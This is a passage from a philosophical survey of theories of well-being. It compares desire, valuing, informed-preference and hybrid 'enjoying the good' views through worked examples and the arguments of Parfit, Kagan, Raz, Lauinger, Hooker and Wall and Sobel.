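Pallies uses an example to support having two attitudes rather than one scale of preference. Three violinists play at a party, too absorbed to ever find out whether anyone listened. Newbie would be thrilled to have an audience but doesn't expect one. Diva takes an audience for granted and hates the idea of being ignored. Paycheck only wants to be paid. Newbie and Diva both prefer being listened to. But if the guests listen, this seems very good for Newbie and of little importance to Diva, and if they don't, it seems very bad for Diva and of little importance to Newbie. A theory on which frustrating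 a desire is exactly as bad as satisfying it is good could not distinguish the two. The example won't persuade readers who doubt that attention they never learn of can benefit them, but the same asymmetry seems to exist between people who do find out.

Heathwood also thinks attraction and pleasure are closely connected, but he would explain pleasure in terms of attraction rather than the reverse. On his view, you take pleasure in something when it attracts you and you believe it is the case. The two theories will often have the same implications about what is good for somebody.

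The remaining candidate is valuing. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) sets out a theory, which he developed along with Valerie Tiberius and others, that it is good for people to realise their values. To value something, in his sense, you must want, like or love it for its own sake for some time. You must also identify with that attitude, treat it as justifying what you do, and know roughly what the thing is like. You benefit when you knowingly realise a value through your own activity, and more so if the value is more important to you.

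This excludes urges and whims, as well as the recovery of Parfit's stranger, because you did nothing to bring it about. It also makes it harder to increase your well-being by cultivating desires that are easy to satisfy, since it is difficult to change what you really care about. It could even change the verdict on Ruth. If she regards her year of sea glass as a treat, but thinks her life is about things like finding out how the harbour changed, a values theorist could recommend the archive without mentioning objective worth.

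But counting only values can leave out too much. If you feel like eating a nice apple you see at a market and do, this is surely slightly good for you, although apples are not among your values. Values can also be bad guides to what is good for someone. Raibley discusses Daniel Haybron's example of Claudia, a lawyer who cares more about wealth and status than about being happy. She has plenty of both but is stressed, anxious and mildly depressed. Raibley also considers a woman with anorexia who fully endorses her wish to stay dangerously thin. It is hard to believe that every skipped meal is good for her in itself.

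Pallies objects that valuing something without taking pleasure in it does not benefit anyone. In Pallies's example, Eva's parents taught her that walking to work through the park is better than walking through the city. She still thinks so, but she has never taken any pleasure in the park. If she gradually stopped valuing these walks, she would not seem to lose anything. Raibley could answer that valuing is partly emotional, but he counts wanting or esteeming something as enough for the emotional part, and Eva may do both without pleasure.

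His own solution to the problem cases is a revised theory, on which you do well to the extent that your life resembles that of a well-functioning agent, who realises her values and is stably disposed to go on doing so. Health, happiness and rationality are parts of that disposition, so he counts them as "basic goods". Claudia then does less well because she is unhappy, and the woman with anorexia because she is ruining her health. The apple counts for a little. These seem to be the right results, but health now benefits people whether or not they value it, so the theory no longer relies on their attitudes alone.

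### Informed preferences

Whichever attitude we choose, people can be mistaken about what they are getting. Sobel (2009) gives two examples in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried some. Cases like these have led many philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century and Peter Railton in the twentieth, to say that what is good for you depends on what you would want if you were well informed.

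The filter is less necessary than these examples suggest. A theorist who adds up satisfactions and frustrations can already count the marriage as bad for the woman, as with the polluted river. The same theorist can also say that the pineapple is good for the man because he will want to be eating it once he starts.

The filter can also give wrong answers. Suppose Ruth knew vividly what it is like to do everything a person could do with a year. She might lose all interest in sea glass. It wouldn't follow that sea glass does nothing for the actual Ruth, who has done none of these things and loves it. Railton's version avoids this problem because it counts what an informed Ruth would want *for* her actual self, and she might well want her to have the sea glass. But an adviser who has lived through every possibility would be a very strange person. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction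 Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) reports that Don Loeb and Connie Rosati both doubt that someone so different from you could have the authority to settle what is good for you.

Fumagalli agrees that theories of well-being should not rely on the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The theory he defends relies on the preferences people can form with accurate information about their options and some degree of consistency. (A consistent person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, for example, also prefers tea to milk.) The amount of information needed can vary with the person and the choice.

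Fumagalli answers five objections, mostly from economists and philosophers of economics. Robert Sugden and his co-authors complained that economists who "correct" people's preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in one. Fumagalli replies that we can check whether a preference meets the conditions without assuming anything about the process that produced it. Another objection is that nobody can work out people's informed preferences, because their choices change with how the options are presented. He replies that we can often work out a good deal. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel devised a method that counts one option as better for you than another if you never choose the other when the first is available, ignoring choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. When your choices conflict,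 the method may yield only a range, such as the least and most you would pay for something.

Two more objections are that "preference" is ambiguous between choices and mental attitudes, and that economists should replace preferences with something more basic, such as desires or brain measurements. Fumagalli answers that different conceptions of preference suit different purposes, and that the proposed replacements have serious problems too. These answers may be enough for evaluating policies, but someone who wants to know what well-being consists in has to resolve the ambiguity. For example, the smoker's month went well judged by his choices but badly judged by what attracted him.

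The most important objection here comes from Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman, who ask why a thing should be good for somebody just because she prefers it, however well informed she is. Fumagalli replies that a preference theory allows for many goods, such as friendship, as long as each is good because it satisfies informed preferences. He adds that most cases are not controversial, and that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people "higher welfare-relevant payoffs". But an objective list theorist would agree about the uncontroversial cases, so they don't favour either side. And if we can tell which preferences bring more welfare, we seem to be judging them by some other idea of welfare. Fumagalli could say that informed people better achieve their own goals, but then we would need to know why achieving those goals is good for them.

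### Whether idealising is objectivism in disguise

David Enoch had raised a more general version of this worry in 2005. He compared preferences to a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on it, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if wanting things makes them good for us, why should we improve our wants before relying on them? Enoch thought the natural reason is that our wants help us detect value that is already there. People who appeal to informed preferences either accept this reason, which makes them objectivists, or are adjusting their theory to get the answers they already believe.

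Sobel replies that there is a simpler reason to want information: it shows you what the options are really like. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, you might have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. You could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody involved is aiming at a particular answer. None of this assumes that some flavour is best for her apart from her liking it. Sobel also points out that people trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose one whose results are so hard to work out. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

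I think Sobel is right about information. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He has no wish to drink petrol, and a theorist can say so without assuming anything about objective value. But this defence only covers facts about what the options are like. If a theorist says that a properly informed grass counter would see that counting is worthless, she is using objective value to decide which preferences count, and Enoch's charge is correct.

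### Preferences about one's own life

Requiring preferences to be informed doesn't exclude those that have too little to do with the person who holds them. Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but he doesn't think their flourishing will make his own life better. The obvious response is to count only preferences about your own life, but it is hard to say exactly which those are.

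Mark Overvold made the most careful attempt to specify which preferences count, which Sobel examines in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (1998). Overvold counted a preference only if what you want could not be the case at a given time unless you existed then. This test includes your wish to finish a novel but excludes your wish for the twenty-fifth century to flourish. However, it also includes your wish for your husband to be happy, only because he can't be *your* husband unless you exist. So Overvold added that your own involvement must be the reason you want it. Your husband's happiness then benefits you only to the extent that you care about causing it or being there to see it, beyond how much you care that he is happy.

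This filter admits some preferences that it should exclude. Keeping your promise essentially involves you, since nobody else can do it, but people often make considerable sacrifices to keep promises. The filter also wrongly excludes some preferences. Heathwood gives the example of a sports fan whose heart's desire is for her team to win. The team's victory isn't about her, but it seems good for her. As he notes, no hedonist would refuse to count her pleasure in the victory, so it would be odd for a desire theorist to refuse to count her desire for it. Raibley's requirement that you help to bring the result about would exclude her desire too.

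### Moral and self-sacrificing preferences

Overvold is better known for an objection to desire theories. If doing what you most want, all things considered, is always in your interest, then you can never knowingly sacrifice your own interests. In Heathwood's version, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so your friend can have it. You crave the slice all evening but still think you did the right thing. You obviously sacrificed something, even though you got the outcome you preferred.

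A desire theorist can deal with larger sacrifices by counting later satisfactions. If you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five people, you lose everything you would have gone on to want and get. Counting later satisfactions doesn't help with the pizza, because giving it up loses you no future satisfactions. It also brings back the problem of Parfit's addict, which seems to arise because we add satisfactions up.

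Counting moral preferences also has the strange result that a person's concern for fairness can reduce her share when we divide things. Sobel discusses a case of Allan Gibbard's in which Iago wants a whole cake and Desdemona, who would happily eat all of it, thinks it fair to take half. If we treat both preferences as measures of self-interest and split the difference, Desdemona gets a quarter. Suppose she accepts this as the fair result and now prefers it. Splitting the difference again gives her an eighth, then a sixteenth, until Iago has practically the whole cake.

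Sidgwick counted only what a person desires "for himself", and Railton counted only non-moral preferences. But removing moral preferences still leaves some that have little to do with well-being. Sobel says that if he developed a desire to maximise the well-being of everyone called David, it would not be a moral preference, but satisfying it wouldn't directly benefit him either. People loyal to a country or a university department may likewise care about its success far more than they gain from it.

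Excluding moral preferences also excludes some that matter. If you would love to see your friend enjoy the slice of pizza, and would feel rotten if you took it yourself, Heathwood thinks it may well be better for you to give it away. He would decide which desires count by *how* you want something, instead of by what the desire is about or where it came from. Giving up the slice may not be a sacrifice if you do it gladly. But if you do it only because you think you should, you are attracted to the slice and not to giving it up, so you have made a sacrifice.

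That seems fine for pizza, but is harder to accept when the stakes are higher. Raibley imagines a dissident who cares so much about democratic reform that a protest leading to years in prison would realise her values better than anything else she could do. He suggests she may still be sacrificing herself, because in prison she will lose her health, happiness and the company of other people. I find this convincing, but the argument works only if losing those things is bad for her in a way that getting what she most values doesn't cancel out.

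Screening preferences has another drawback, even when done well. Suppose a woman would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest than get an important boost to her career. We can sensibly say that the boost would be better for her. But if we try to help her by promoting only her well-being, we will give her the boost and ignore the forest. Sobel compares this to a waiter who hears you order a salad, asks what you would have if health were no concern, and then brings you ice cream. He concludes that morality should let people decide which of their concerns others take into account on their behalf, not that saving the forest must be good for her. Someone building a theory of well-being should therefore expect it to leave out some of what people care about most, and shouldn't weaken the screening just to include those things.

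### Griffin's list

James Griffin tried for years to make an informed-desire theory work, most fully in his 1986 book *Well-Being*. He rejected hedonism because a bitter truth can be better for someone than a comfortable delusion. He also thought the usual objective lists did not sufficiently reflect differences between people. But he recognised that our desires extend far beyond our own lives, and Sobel complains that Griffin's way of selecting the ones relevant to well-being was openly circular.

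Griffin's later solution is a list. He says that only happiness, knowledge, accomplishment, personal relations and a few other things make a life better. The flourishing of people in the twenty-fifth century isn't on the list, so we can leave it out without asking whose existence it logically requires. The sports fan's joy does count, because it is a form of happiness.

Griffin refused to call his theory either objective or subjective, though it may sound like an ordinary objective list. People usually call a theory subjective if it makes value depend on desire, and objective if it doesn't. Griffin thought that when you come to understand what is good about accomplishing something, seeing the point of it and being drawn to it go together, so he saw no reason to say that either comes first. You don't first notice a neutral fact and then happen to want it, or first detect its value and then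 decide whether to care.

That is a plausible description of how people often come to value things. It is less helpful when someone understands a thing but doesn't want it much. Ruth knows what the archive year would be like and still wants it only mildly. Griffin could say that she can't have fully appreciated it, but then he is open to Enoch's charge. If he accepts that she has, he must say whether the knowledge is good for her anyway.

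The labels may also matter more than Griffin thought. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, argue that a theory is subjective if it says that well-being is grounded partly in *warrantless* attitudes, meaning attitudes that nothing about their object calls for. Ruth's preference for green glass over brown is an example. Is the green glass good for her partly because she happens to like green, or only because she enjoys it and enjoyment is on the list? Griffin can decline to call his theory subjective or objective, but he would still have to answer this question.

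None of the filters discussed so far excludes a grass counter who knows all about grass, loves counting it and regards it as his life's work. His preference is informed and about his own life, and he isn't sacrificing himself for anyone. A theorist who thinks the grass counter would benefit more from doing something worthwhile must either also filter preferences by the worth of their objects, or accept that counting benefits him but add goods other than satisfied preferences. Pallies leaves room for other goods, since hedonic subjectivism explains only how attitudes make things good for us, and knowledge or achievement might be good for us even without those attitudes.

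## Requiring both: well-being as wanting or enjoying what is good

Some philosophers think the grass counter gains nothing from counting, however much he loves it, and that Ruth would gain nothing from a list of dredging dates she doesn't care about. They can get both results from a single rule:

> A thing is part of someone's well-being just when, and because, (a) she engages with it and (b) it is objectively good.

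This is Woodard's joint necessity model, slightly reworded. "Engages with" stands for whichever favouring attitude a theorist prefers, such as enjoying, wanting or loving. Neither condition is enough alone, but anything that meets both benefits the person. A hedonist who came to believe that people only ever enjoy worthwhile things could accept everything in the rule except the "because", since she would deny that worth is part of the explanation.

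### Parfit's suggestion

The best-known source of this idea is a passage in Parfit's 1984 appendix, which describes an argument some hedonists make. They claim that knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of beauty would not be good for someone who neither enjoyed them nor wanted them to continue, and conclude that all the value must lie in the enjoyment or the desire. But this follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts would have alone. If knowledge and enjoyment form an organic unity, knowledge could be worthless without enjoyment and still add a great deal when someone enjoys it.

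Perhaps what is good for someone is to have knowledge, act rationally, love and be loved, and be aware of beauty, while strongly wanting these things. On this view, hedonists and objective list theorists each saw "only half of the truth", because each mistook a necessary condition for a sufficient one.

Parfit suggested this view without endorsing it, and left two things open. He says that either half without the other would have "little or no value". If it has none, both halves are necessary, but if it has a little, neither is. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, calls a hybrid theory radical if it gives either half alone no value, and moderate if it gives it a little. Parfit also moves between pleasure and wanting as if they were interchangeable. The smoker who spends a month craving cigarettes shows that people can do what they most want, in one sense, and have a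 terrible time, so later philosophers have had to specify which attitude they mean.

### Enjoying the good

In 1999 Robert Adams described well-being as "enjoyment of the excellent". Shelly Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, explores the view that you are well off if and only if your life contains objective goods and you take pleasure in them.

You have to enjoy the good things themselves, not just have them while getting pleasure from something else. If you read a fine poem while eating chocolate and enjoy only the chocolate, you aren't enjoying the good. Hurka, who uses this example, adds that you have to enjoy the poem for what makes it good. It doesn't count if you are pleased to be reading it only because it will impress somebody you want to sleep with.

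Kagan also wants the good to be responsible for the pleasure. Suppose a drug makes you glad of a friendship, and would have made you just as glad if your friend had secretly dropped you years ago. The friendship is real and good, but your pleasure has little to do with it. Kagan also suggests that enjoying a good involves believing that it is good. That seems too demanding. A two-year-old who delights in her father's company probably has no beliefs about its value, but it would be strange to say that his company doesn't benefit her. It would be enough to require that she enjoys his company for the features that in fact make it good.

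It is also unclear how close in time the enjoyment has to be to the activity. Adams describes someone who swims the English Channel. Her hours in the water may be cold, anxious and exhausting, but if she savours the achievement afterwards, it is natural to count the swim among the things she enjoys in her life. It is harder to count it if she first feels pleasure about it thirty years later.

The slogan "enjoying the good" is ambiguous, and Fanciullo argues that three ways of reading it lead to trouble. Suppose somebody enjoys knowing some history. On the first reading, the knowledge is good for her, but only if she enjoys it. It is then hard to see why enjoyment, which isn't good for her in itself on this reading, should be able to make the knowledge good for her. On the second reading, the enjoyment is what is good for her, and only pleasures taken in good things count. This avoids the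 first problem, because enjoyment no longer has to make something else good for her. But it implies that a long life of delightful illusions in an experience machine would be no better for someone than never having lived. On the third reading, both the knowledge and the enjoyment are good for her, but each only when the other is present, and the theory has both problems.

On the remaining reading, the constituent of her well-being is the whole, her *enjoying something good*, rather than either part. This seems to be the best version. It avoids the problem of dormant value, since the knowledge alone has no value for her that enjoyment could release. It doesn't help with the life of illusions, because that life contains no enjoyment of anything good.

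Kagan holds that reading poetry when you want to doesn't make you well off unless you also enjoy it. Hurka sees no reason to require enjoyment in particular, since wanting to read a good poem seems just as fitting a response to it as enjoying it. Someone who thinks pleasure is good in itself can add it as a separate item, but that wouldn't explain why only pleasure can combine with the poem to produce a benefit.

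### Pursuing, loving and wanting what is good

In Joseph Raz's version, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), well-being consists mainly in success at worthwhile goals, which include relationships and commitments as well as projects. You have to pursue a goal yourself, whether or not you enjoy achieving it. If Ruth wanted to finish the harbour history and her friends finished it without her, Raz would say she had gained nothing, even though the book she wanted now exists.

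Raz says that success in our goals is the *major* determinant of well-being, not the only one, because he thinks our biological needs matter too. He also says that being mistaken about the value of what you pursue affects how successful your life is, but as Woodard points out, he doesn't explicitly say that success in a worthless goal contributes nothing.

Richard Kraut, who devised the example of the icicle fanatic, proposed in 1994 that a good life requires you to love something, that it be worth loving, and that you be related to it in the right way. Someone who loves music but never hears any would presumably fail only the last condition. By 2007 Kraut had abandoned this view and thought that getting what you want was no part of what makes a thing good for you.

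In Stephen Darwall's version, a good human life consists of activities in which we appreciate worth and merit. He says only that this is the major source of what is good for us, so one small benefit that involves no appreciation of anything worthwhile wouldn't refute him. On a cautious reading, a single small counterexample wouldn't refute Raz either.

William Lauinger combines desire with a fairly standard objective list. In *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* (Lauinger 2013), the "basic goods" are accomplishment, friendship, health, knowledge, pleasure and aesthetic experience. Lauinger thinks these become good *for you* when you desire them, whereas an objective list theorist would say that they are good for everyone. He thinks they have some other kind of objective value even before you desire them, and is inclined to say that they perfect us as human beings.

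A particular event then benefits you if it is an instance of a basic good and satisfies one of your desires. The desire can be general. If you want aesthetic experience and happen to hear a beautiful song you didn't know existed, hearing it is good for you, even though you couldn't have wanted to hear that particular song. This is an advantage over theories that require you to have wanted the specific thing you get.

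In 2021 Lauinger restated the theory as a combination of two pictures of human beings. In the first, which is broadly Aristotelian, we have capacities we need to exercise to function well as humans. In the second, influenced by the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, each of us is an individual with her own set of desires. Lauinger thinks each picture is half of the truth, much as Parfit thought about hedonism and the objective list.

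Oh (2024), in *An Individual-Based Hybrid Well-Being Theory*, also draws on perfectionism, roughly the idea that what is good for us is to develop our human nature. Oh accepts that there are objective goods and uses perfectionism to explain why different people share many of them. In those respects, Oh's theory is more like a perfectionist objective theory than like Kagan's. Calling the theory a hybrid doesn't commit Oh to the view that a person must want or enjoy each good for it to benefit her.

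### Goals we want only if they are worthwhile

Raz supports the claim that worth is necessary with the example of Jane, who goes to art school because she believes it is worthwhile. If she is wrong, Raz thinks that achieving her goal would do nothing for her and that failing would be a blessing in disguise. He adds that Jane's own attitude supports this, because she wants not to go if art school is worthless.

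Many of our goals are conditional in this way. People who spend ten years writing a book usually want to have written it only if it is any good. But Wall and Sobel reply that some goals are not. A person can collect trivial objects just because she likes them, as she might like one flavour more than another, without thinking that collecting them is valuable. If her goal has a condition, it may only be that she finds the objects agreeable once she has them. Ruth, for example, doesn't believe that green sea glass deserves a year of anyone's time, and she would regret spending a year on it only if it bored her.

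Even Jane's case doesn't show that worth is necessary for everyone's well-being, as Raz needs it to. If she wants to go to art school only on the condition that it is worthwhile, a desire theorist can say that going to a worthless one doesn't give her what she wants. Worth then matters to her well-being because she cares about it. Raz would need an example of someone who doesn't care whether her goal is worthwhile, and whose success still seems to do her no good.

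Woodard finds a deeper argument in Raz, which is that well-being is success in practical life, including reasoning well about what to do. Someone who pursues a worthless goal has failed to recognise that it is worthless, so she has failed at part of what well-being consists in. This is plausible for people who are wrong about the value of their life's work, but it doesn't seem to apply to Ruth, who has no false beliefs about sea glass.

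### Pleasure in things with no particular worth

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker (2015) imagines Ajay, who has had some success in worthwhile goals. Someone introduces him to a drink, which he then savours every night before bed. Nothing else changes. Hooker thinks Ajay is now slightly better off, even though the drink has nothing to do with any worthwhile goal, and that the same would be true if he started having especially pleasant dreams.

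It is hard to deny that Ajay's drink does him some good, but Raz's view implies that it doesn't. Raz wrote in 1995 that enjoying the sun on a beach or noticing a pretty rose doesn't make your life better unless you are a beach bum or a flower lover. In that case the pleasure fits in with what you do and contributes a tiny amount to your success at it. Hooker agrees that the rose means more to the flower lover, but he doesn't think it follows that the rose does nothing for anyone else. He is willing to say that perhaps no amount of passive pleasure is worth choosing over a significant amount of some other good. That would preserve much of what Raz cares about without implying that the drink does Ajay no good.

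Adams suggests a more surprising reply, that when we enjoy physical pleasure we are normally enjoying healthy life, which is an excellence. Kagan suggests that every sensory pleasure might be an enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. If so, Ajay is enjoying something good when he enjoys his drink.

This reply doesn't fit well with Kagan's account of how an enjoyment must be connected to its object. Ajay enjoys the taste, but he needn't be thinking about his body or have any view about whether it is good. If someone who is pleased only by the impression a poem will make isn't enjoying the poem, it is hard to see why Ajay is enjoying his body when he is pleased only by the drink. The reply also covers only some pleasures. Woodard points out that someone might enjoy counting grains of sand, which is no more a bodily pleasure than doing algebra.

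Lauinger can give a simpler answer because pleasure is on his list. Ajay wants pleasure and the drink gives him some, so it benefits him. But then counting must also benefit a grass counter who enjoys it and wants pleasure, and the shore year must benefit Ruth. With pleasure on the list, the requirement of objective worth excludes joyless projects, like the icicle fanatic's, but very few enjoyable ones. A theorist who adopted joint necessity because she thought the happy grass counter gained nothing would have to leave pleasure off the list and find another answer about Ajay.

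Fanciullo argues that *every* pleasure is at least a little good for the person who has it, including pleasure in another person's suffering. He compares never existing with an endless life in which someone feels this pleasure, as intensely as possible, at every moment. He thinks the endless life, however detestable, would be better for that person, and that the simplest explanation is that the pleasure always does some good. But comparisons with never existing are hard to think about clearly, and Ajay's drink illustrates the basic point without one.

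### Achievement without enjoyment

The opposite objection is that a thing can be good for you even if you have no favouring attitude toward it. In 2012 Alexander Sarch imagined a person who can't feel pleasure or pain because of a genetic fluke, but who pursues and achieves many remarkable goals. Sarch thinks this person's life is surely better than it would have been if he had spent it watching paint dry, just as joylessly.

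If Sarch is right, this is a problem for Adams and Kagan, but not for everyone who accepts joint necessity. The joyless achiever sets out to do what he does, so he meets Raz's condition. He also meets Lauinger's, because Lauinger counts you as desiring something if you are motivated to bring it about for its own sake, whether or not you feel anything. (On Heathwood's view of desire as genuine attraction, it is less clear that he wants his achievements in the sense that matters.)

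Hurka gives a different example, in which people have no interest in the good at all. Suppose Picasso painted, or Tiger Woods played golf, only for money. If counting blades of grass had paid better, they would have done that instead. Hurka stipulates that both men have plenty of pleasure in their lives, including love and, for Woods, walks down sunny fairways, so that we aren't just reacting to how bleak their lives sound. He thinks they are considerably better off than if they had earned the same money by counting grass.

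This is less convincing than the case of Ajay's drink. The Picasso who paints has done something more impressive than the Picasso who counts. But it isn't obvious that a friend who cares only about how things go for Picasso should be glad that he ended up painting, since he would have counted just as happily.

Defenders of joint necessity can therefore deny that unenjoyed or unwanted achievements benefit anyone. Woodard notes that hedonists deny this too, and few people think it refutes hedonism outright. Hedonists hold that achievements are never good for us in themselves, whereas Kagan thinks they contribute when we enjoy them. A critic may say that this makes hedonism more stable, but a view is not unstable just because it says that something contributes only under a certain condition. Whether it is plausible to deny that these achievements benefit anyone depends on how sure we are about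 the cases.

Kagan would rather explain the critics' judgement than dismiss it. Using the distinction he drew in *Me and My Life* (Kagan 1994), he can say that the joyless achiever's life is going well, although the achiever himself isn't well off. This may be right about the achiever, but it doesn't help with Ajay, whose nightly drink does little for the quality of his life story. If the drink improves anything, it improves how well off he is.

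This paper is also in some tension with Kagan's later view. According to Hurka, Kagan earlier held that only your intrinsic properties, those you have regardless of your relations to other things, could affect how well off you are. That is hard to combine with his later suggestion that you might be better off for enjoying goods outside your own life, such as other people's knowledge.

### Benefits that go against a person's convictions

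Ronald Dworkin appealed to a person's convictions rather than her enjoyment or desires. He held that nothing can make her life better if it goes against what she believes makes a life good. This is plausible for some activities. Even if prayer is valuable, forcing an atheist to pray every morning doesn't seem to give him any of that value.

But people sometimes enjoy and want things that they believe they shouldn't. A woman whose parents taught her that learning is not for women might still believe them, but teach herself to read and secretly love it. If Dworkin is right, reading can't improve her life until she changes her mind. Adams can say that it is already good for her, because she is enjoying something excellent, and that seems the better answer.

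Raz requires something weaker than conviction. He thinks you have to pursue your goals wholeheartedly, which mainly means without resentment, self-hatred or pathological self-doubt, but that you don't need to have reflected on what you are doing and approved of it. He also rejects the view that something can be intrinsically good for you only if you would normally be content to have it and prefer having it to going without.

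Hooker thinks that even requiring wholeheartedness is too demanding. He describes a woman in a relationship she didn't choose, who resents it for years before realising that it is one of the most significant things in her life. She might then think that she had been better off all along than she knew. Hooker says that if this is true, it was true before she thought of it, and would have been true even if she had died without thinking of it. So the relationship benefited her while she resented it. Her distress was also bad for her, and whether she gained overall depends on how great it was.

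A joint necessity theorist doesn't have to accept this. The Channel swimmer enjoys her swim only afterwards, and Adams still counts it as something she enjoys in her life. Similarly, the woman's later appreciation of the relationship may be part of what made it good for her, in which case it would not have been good for her if she had resented it until she died. Hooker assumes that her appreciation only reveals a benefit that was already there. To test this assumption, we should consider only the woman who never changes her mind. Many people will be much less sure that the relationship was good for her.

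### People who lack the desire

Most of these cases are about enjoyment or resentment. Lauinger's theory requires desire, so objective list theorists can object more directly that a good doesn't stop being good for you just because you don't want it. David Brink, for example, thinks intellectually and emotionally rich lives are good for people unconditionally, and that someone who aspires to a shallow life is worse off for it. Lauinger calls this the missing-desires objection and answers it in two steps.

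The first step is to argue that almost nobody lacks the relevant desires. It doesn't surprise us that a friend wants friendship, and we would ask for an explanation only if she didn't. Lauinger thinks that desires for the basic goods are built into us and stable, though we rarely feel them, and that we know about them mainly from what people do. If a man goes to a museum to look at paintings and later flies to the mountains for the scenery, we can explain both trips by saying that he wants to experience beauty. If people had only separate desires for particular paintings and views, it would be a strange coincidence that nearly everyone spends so much of life pursuing instances of the same few goods.

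Lauinger then argues that many apparent exceptions have these desires too. An extreme introvert may want friendship but fear being hurt, or be unwilling to disrupt her routines. A depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish something, but believe he will fail whatever he does, and want even more to avoid further pain. Someone with anorexia may want to be healthy, but see herself as a normal weight, or even fat, when she is dangerously thin.

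These explanations are often plausible, and are useful reminders that people can want things they don't pursue. But Lauinger assumes from the start that everyone has the desires, and gives that assumption the benefit of the doubt in each case, so almost nothing a person does could show that a desire was missing. He also sets aside examples unless we have good evidence that they could happen in a world like ours. And his account of anorexia doesn't fit the woman Raibley discusses, who fully endorses her wish to stay dangerously thin.

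The second step is about the rare people who do lack one of the desires. Lauinger's example is a small group of severely autistic people who, he thinks, never acquire any appreciable desire for friendship. He distinguishes them from autistic writers such as Temple Grandin and Donna Williams, who find relationships difficult but want them. He argues that the people in his example also seem unable to take part in friendship, and that a good you can't take part in can't be a component of your well-being. He concludes that his theory is right to exclude friendship from their well-being.

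His evidence is mainly a 2005 description of the way severely autistic children respond to their parents and other children. This is weak evidence, because outward behaviour can be very misleading about what a person wants. Lauinger himself quotes Williams saying how much she wanted real friendships at a time when fear often led her to turn down invitations.

Even if he is right about these people, the example doesn't help him much, because an objective list theorist can agree that nobody benefits from a friendship she is unable to have. The disagreement is about someone who can have a good but doesn't want it. Knowledge is a better test of this than friendship, since being a friend already involves caring about somebody. A boy with an excellent memory might have a father who talks about Roman history at dinner every night. He grows up understanding a great deal of it, but he has no desire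 to know about Rome, or to know things in general. He isn't depressed or afraid, and since he has the knowledge, he is clearly able to have it.

Lauinger's theory implies that this knowledge is no part of the boy's well-being, but the argument about inability gives us no reason to accept that. Lauinger could reply that we have no good evidence that such a boy could exist. That may be true, but it takes us back to the first step. He has given objective list theorists who think the knowledge benefits the boy no reason to change their minds, and desire theorists already agree with him that it doesn't.

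The first step also creates a problem. Ruth presumably wants knowledge in Lauinger's sense, as nearly everyone does, and knowing the dates when people dredged the harbour is knowledge. Her general desire is therefore enough to make learning each date good for her, although she doesn't care about any of them. But this was one of the conclusions that led people to require an attitude in the first place. Lauinger could avoid it by requiring Ruth to want the particular thing she learns, but then hearing an unknown song would no longer count as a benefit, and missing desires would be common again. He describes his theory as about as close to objectivism as a theory can be without being a version of it. That may be too close for someone whose main worry about objectivism was that it allows things to be good for people who are indifferent to them.

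## Checking that preferences do work of their own

A theory of well-being may require people to want or enjoy what is good for them without giving their preferences real influence over how well their lives go. Suppose a club lets every member vote on its next president, but counts only the votes for the candidate whom the committee already thinks best. The result may still depend on the voting, since the candidate might need a certain number of votes, but the members can't choose anyone else. Similarly, a theorist can mention a person's attitudes throughout and still give her no power to make anything good for herself.

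In 2021 Wall and Sobel proposed a way to tell whether preferences matter in their own right in a theory. They look at what the theory implies about an attitude when nothing about its object calls for it.

### Reflecting value and conferring it

An attitude is warranted if it is a fitting response to the objective value of its object, as delight in a good friend's company is. It is unwarranted if it responds to that value in the wrong way, as when someone enjoys a stranger's suffering. A warrantless attitude, such as Ruth's preference for green glass over brown, doesn't respond to any objective value or disvalue, so neither she nor someone who prefers brown is making a mistake.

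Wall and Sobel distinguish two roles that attitudes can play. Suppose a theorist thinks that reading good poetry benefits people, and that loving it benefits them further. On this theory, two people who read the same poem can differ in well-being just because one of them loves it. But loving the poem adds to that person's well-being only because the poem merits love. Wall and Sobel compare attitudes in this role to the moon, which adds light, but only light that comes from the sun, so we can say that these attitudes *reflect* value.

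An attitude *confers* value if it can make something with no objective value good for a person. Wall and Sobel call this power "sovereign", but it can have limits. For example, someone could hold that getting what you want benefits you unless what you want is immoral. On that theory, Ruth's desire for sea glass still makes sea glass good for her.

This gives a simple test. Preferences have some authority of their own in a theory if and only if the theory lets at least one attitude help explain why something benefits a person even when that thing doesn't warrant the attitude. The theory with the moral limit passes, but Kagan's view that well-being is enjoying the good fails, as does the view that adds a bonus for loving good poetry.

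One might object that the difference is only a matter of degree, because your attitudes seem to have plenty of freedom here too. If you happen to love philosophy, the bonus goes to philosophy, and if you happen to love building houses for homeless people, it goes to that. Wall and Sobel reply that this is the wrong sort of freedom. Colour-blindness may keep the most beautiful paintings from doing you any good, but it doesn't give you a choice about what is good for you. On a theory that gives the bonus only for warranted love, failing to love what most deserves it is either a limitation of this kind or a failure to respond to value that you could have responded to. But Ruth can prefer green glass without any such limitation or mistake.

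The reply is less convincing when two things deserve love equally. Nobody has time to love everything worth loving, and someone who loves Bach but not Vermeer needn't have anything wrong with her. Wall and Sobel's own view of ties suggests that her love of Bach is warranted, but that nothing about Bach warrants loving him *more* than an equally great painter. If her preference makes listening to Bach better for her than looking at a Vermeer, then a preference without warrant confers value. So a theory meant to give preferences no authority may still give them some when two goods are equal or can't be ranked.

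### Hurka's argument that the "hybrids" are objective

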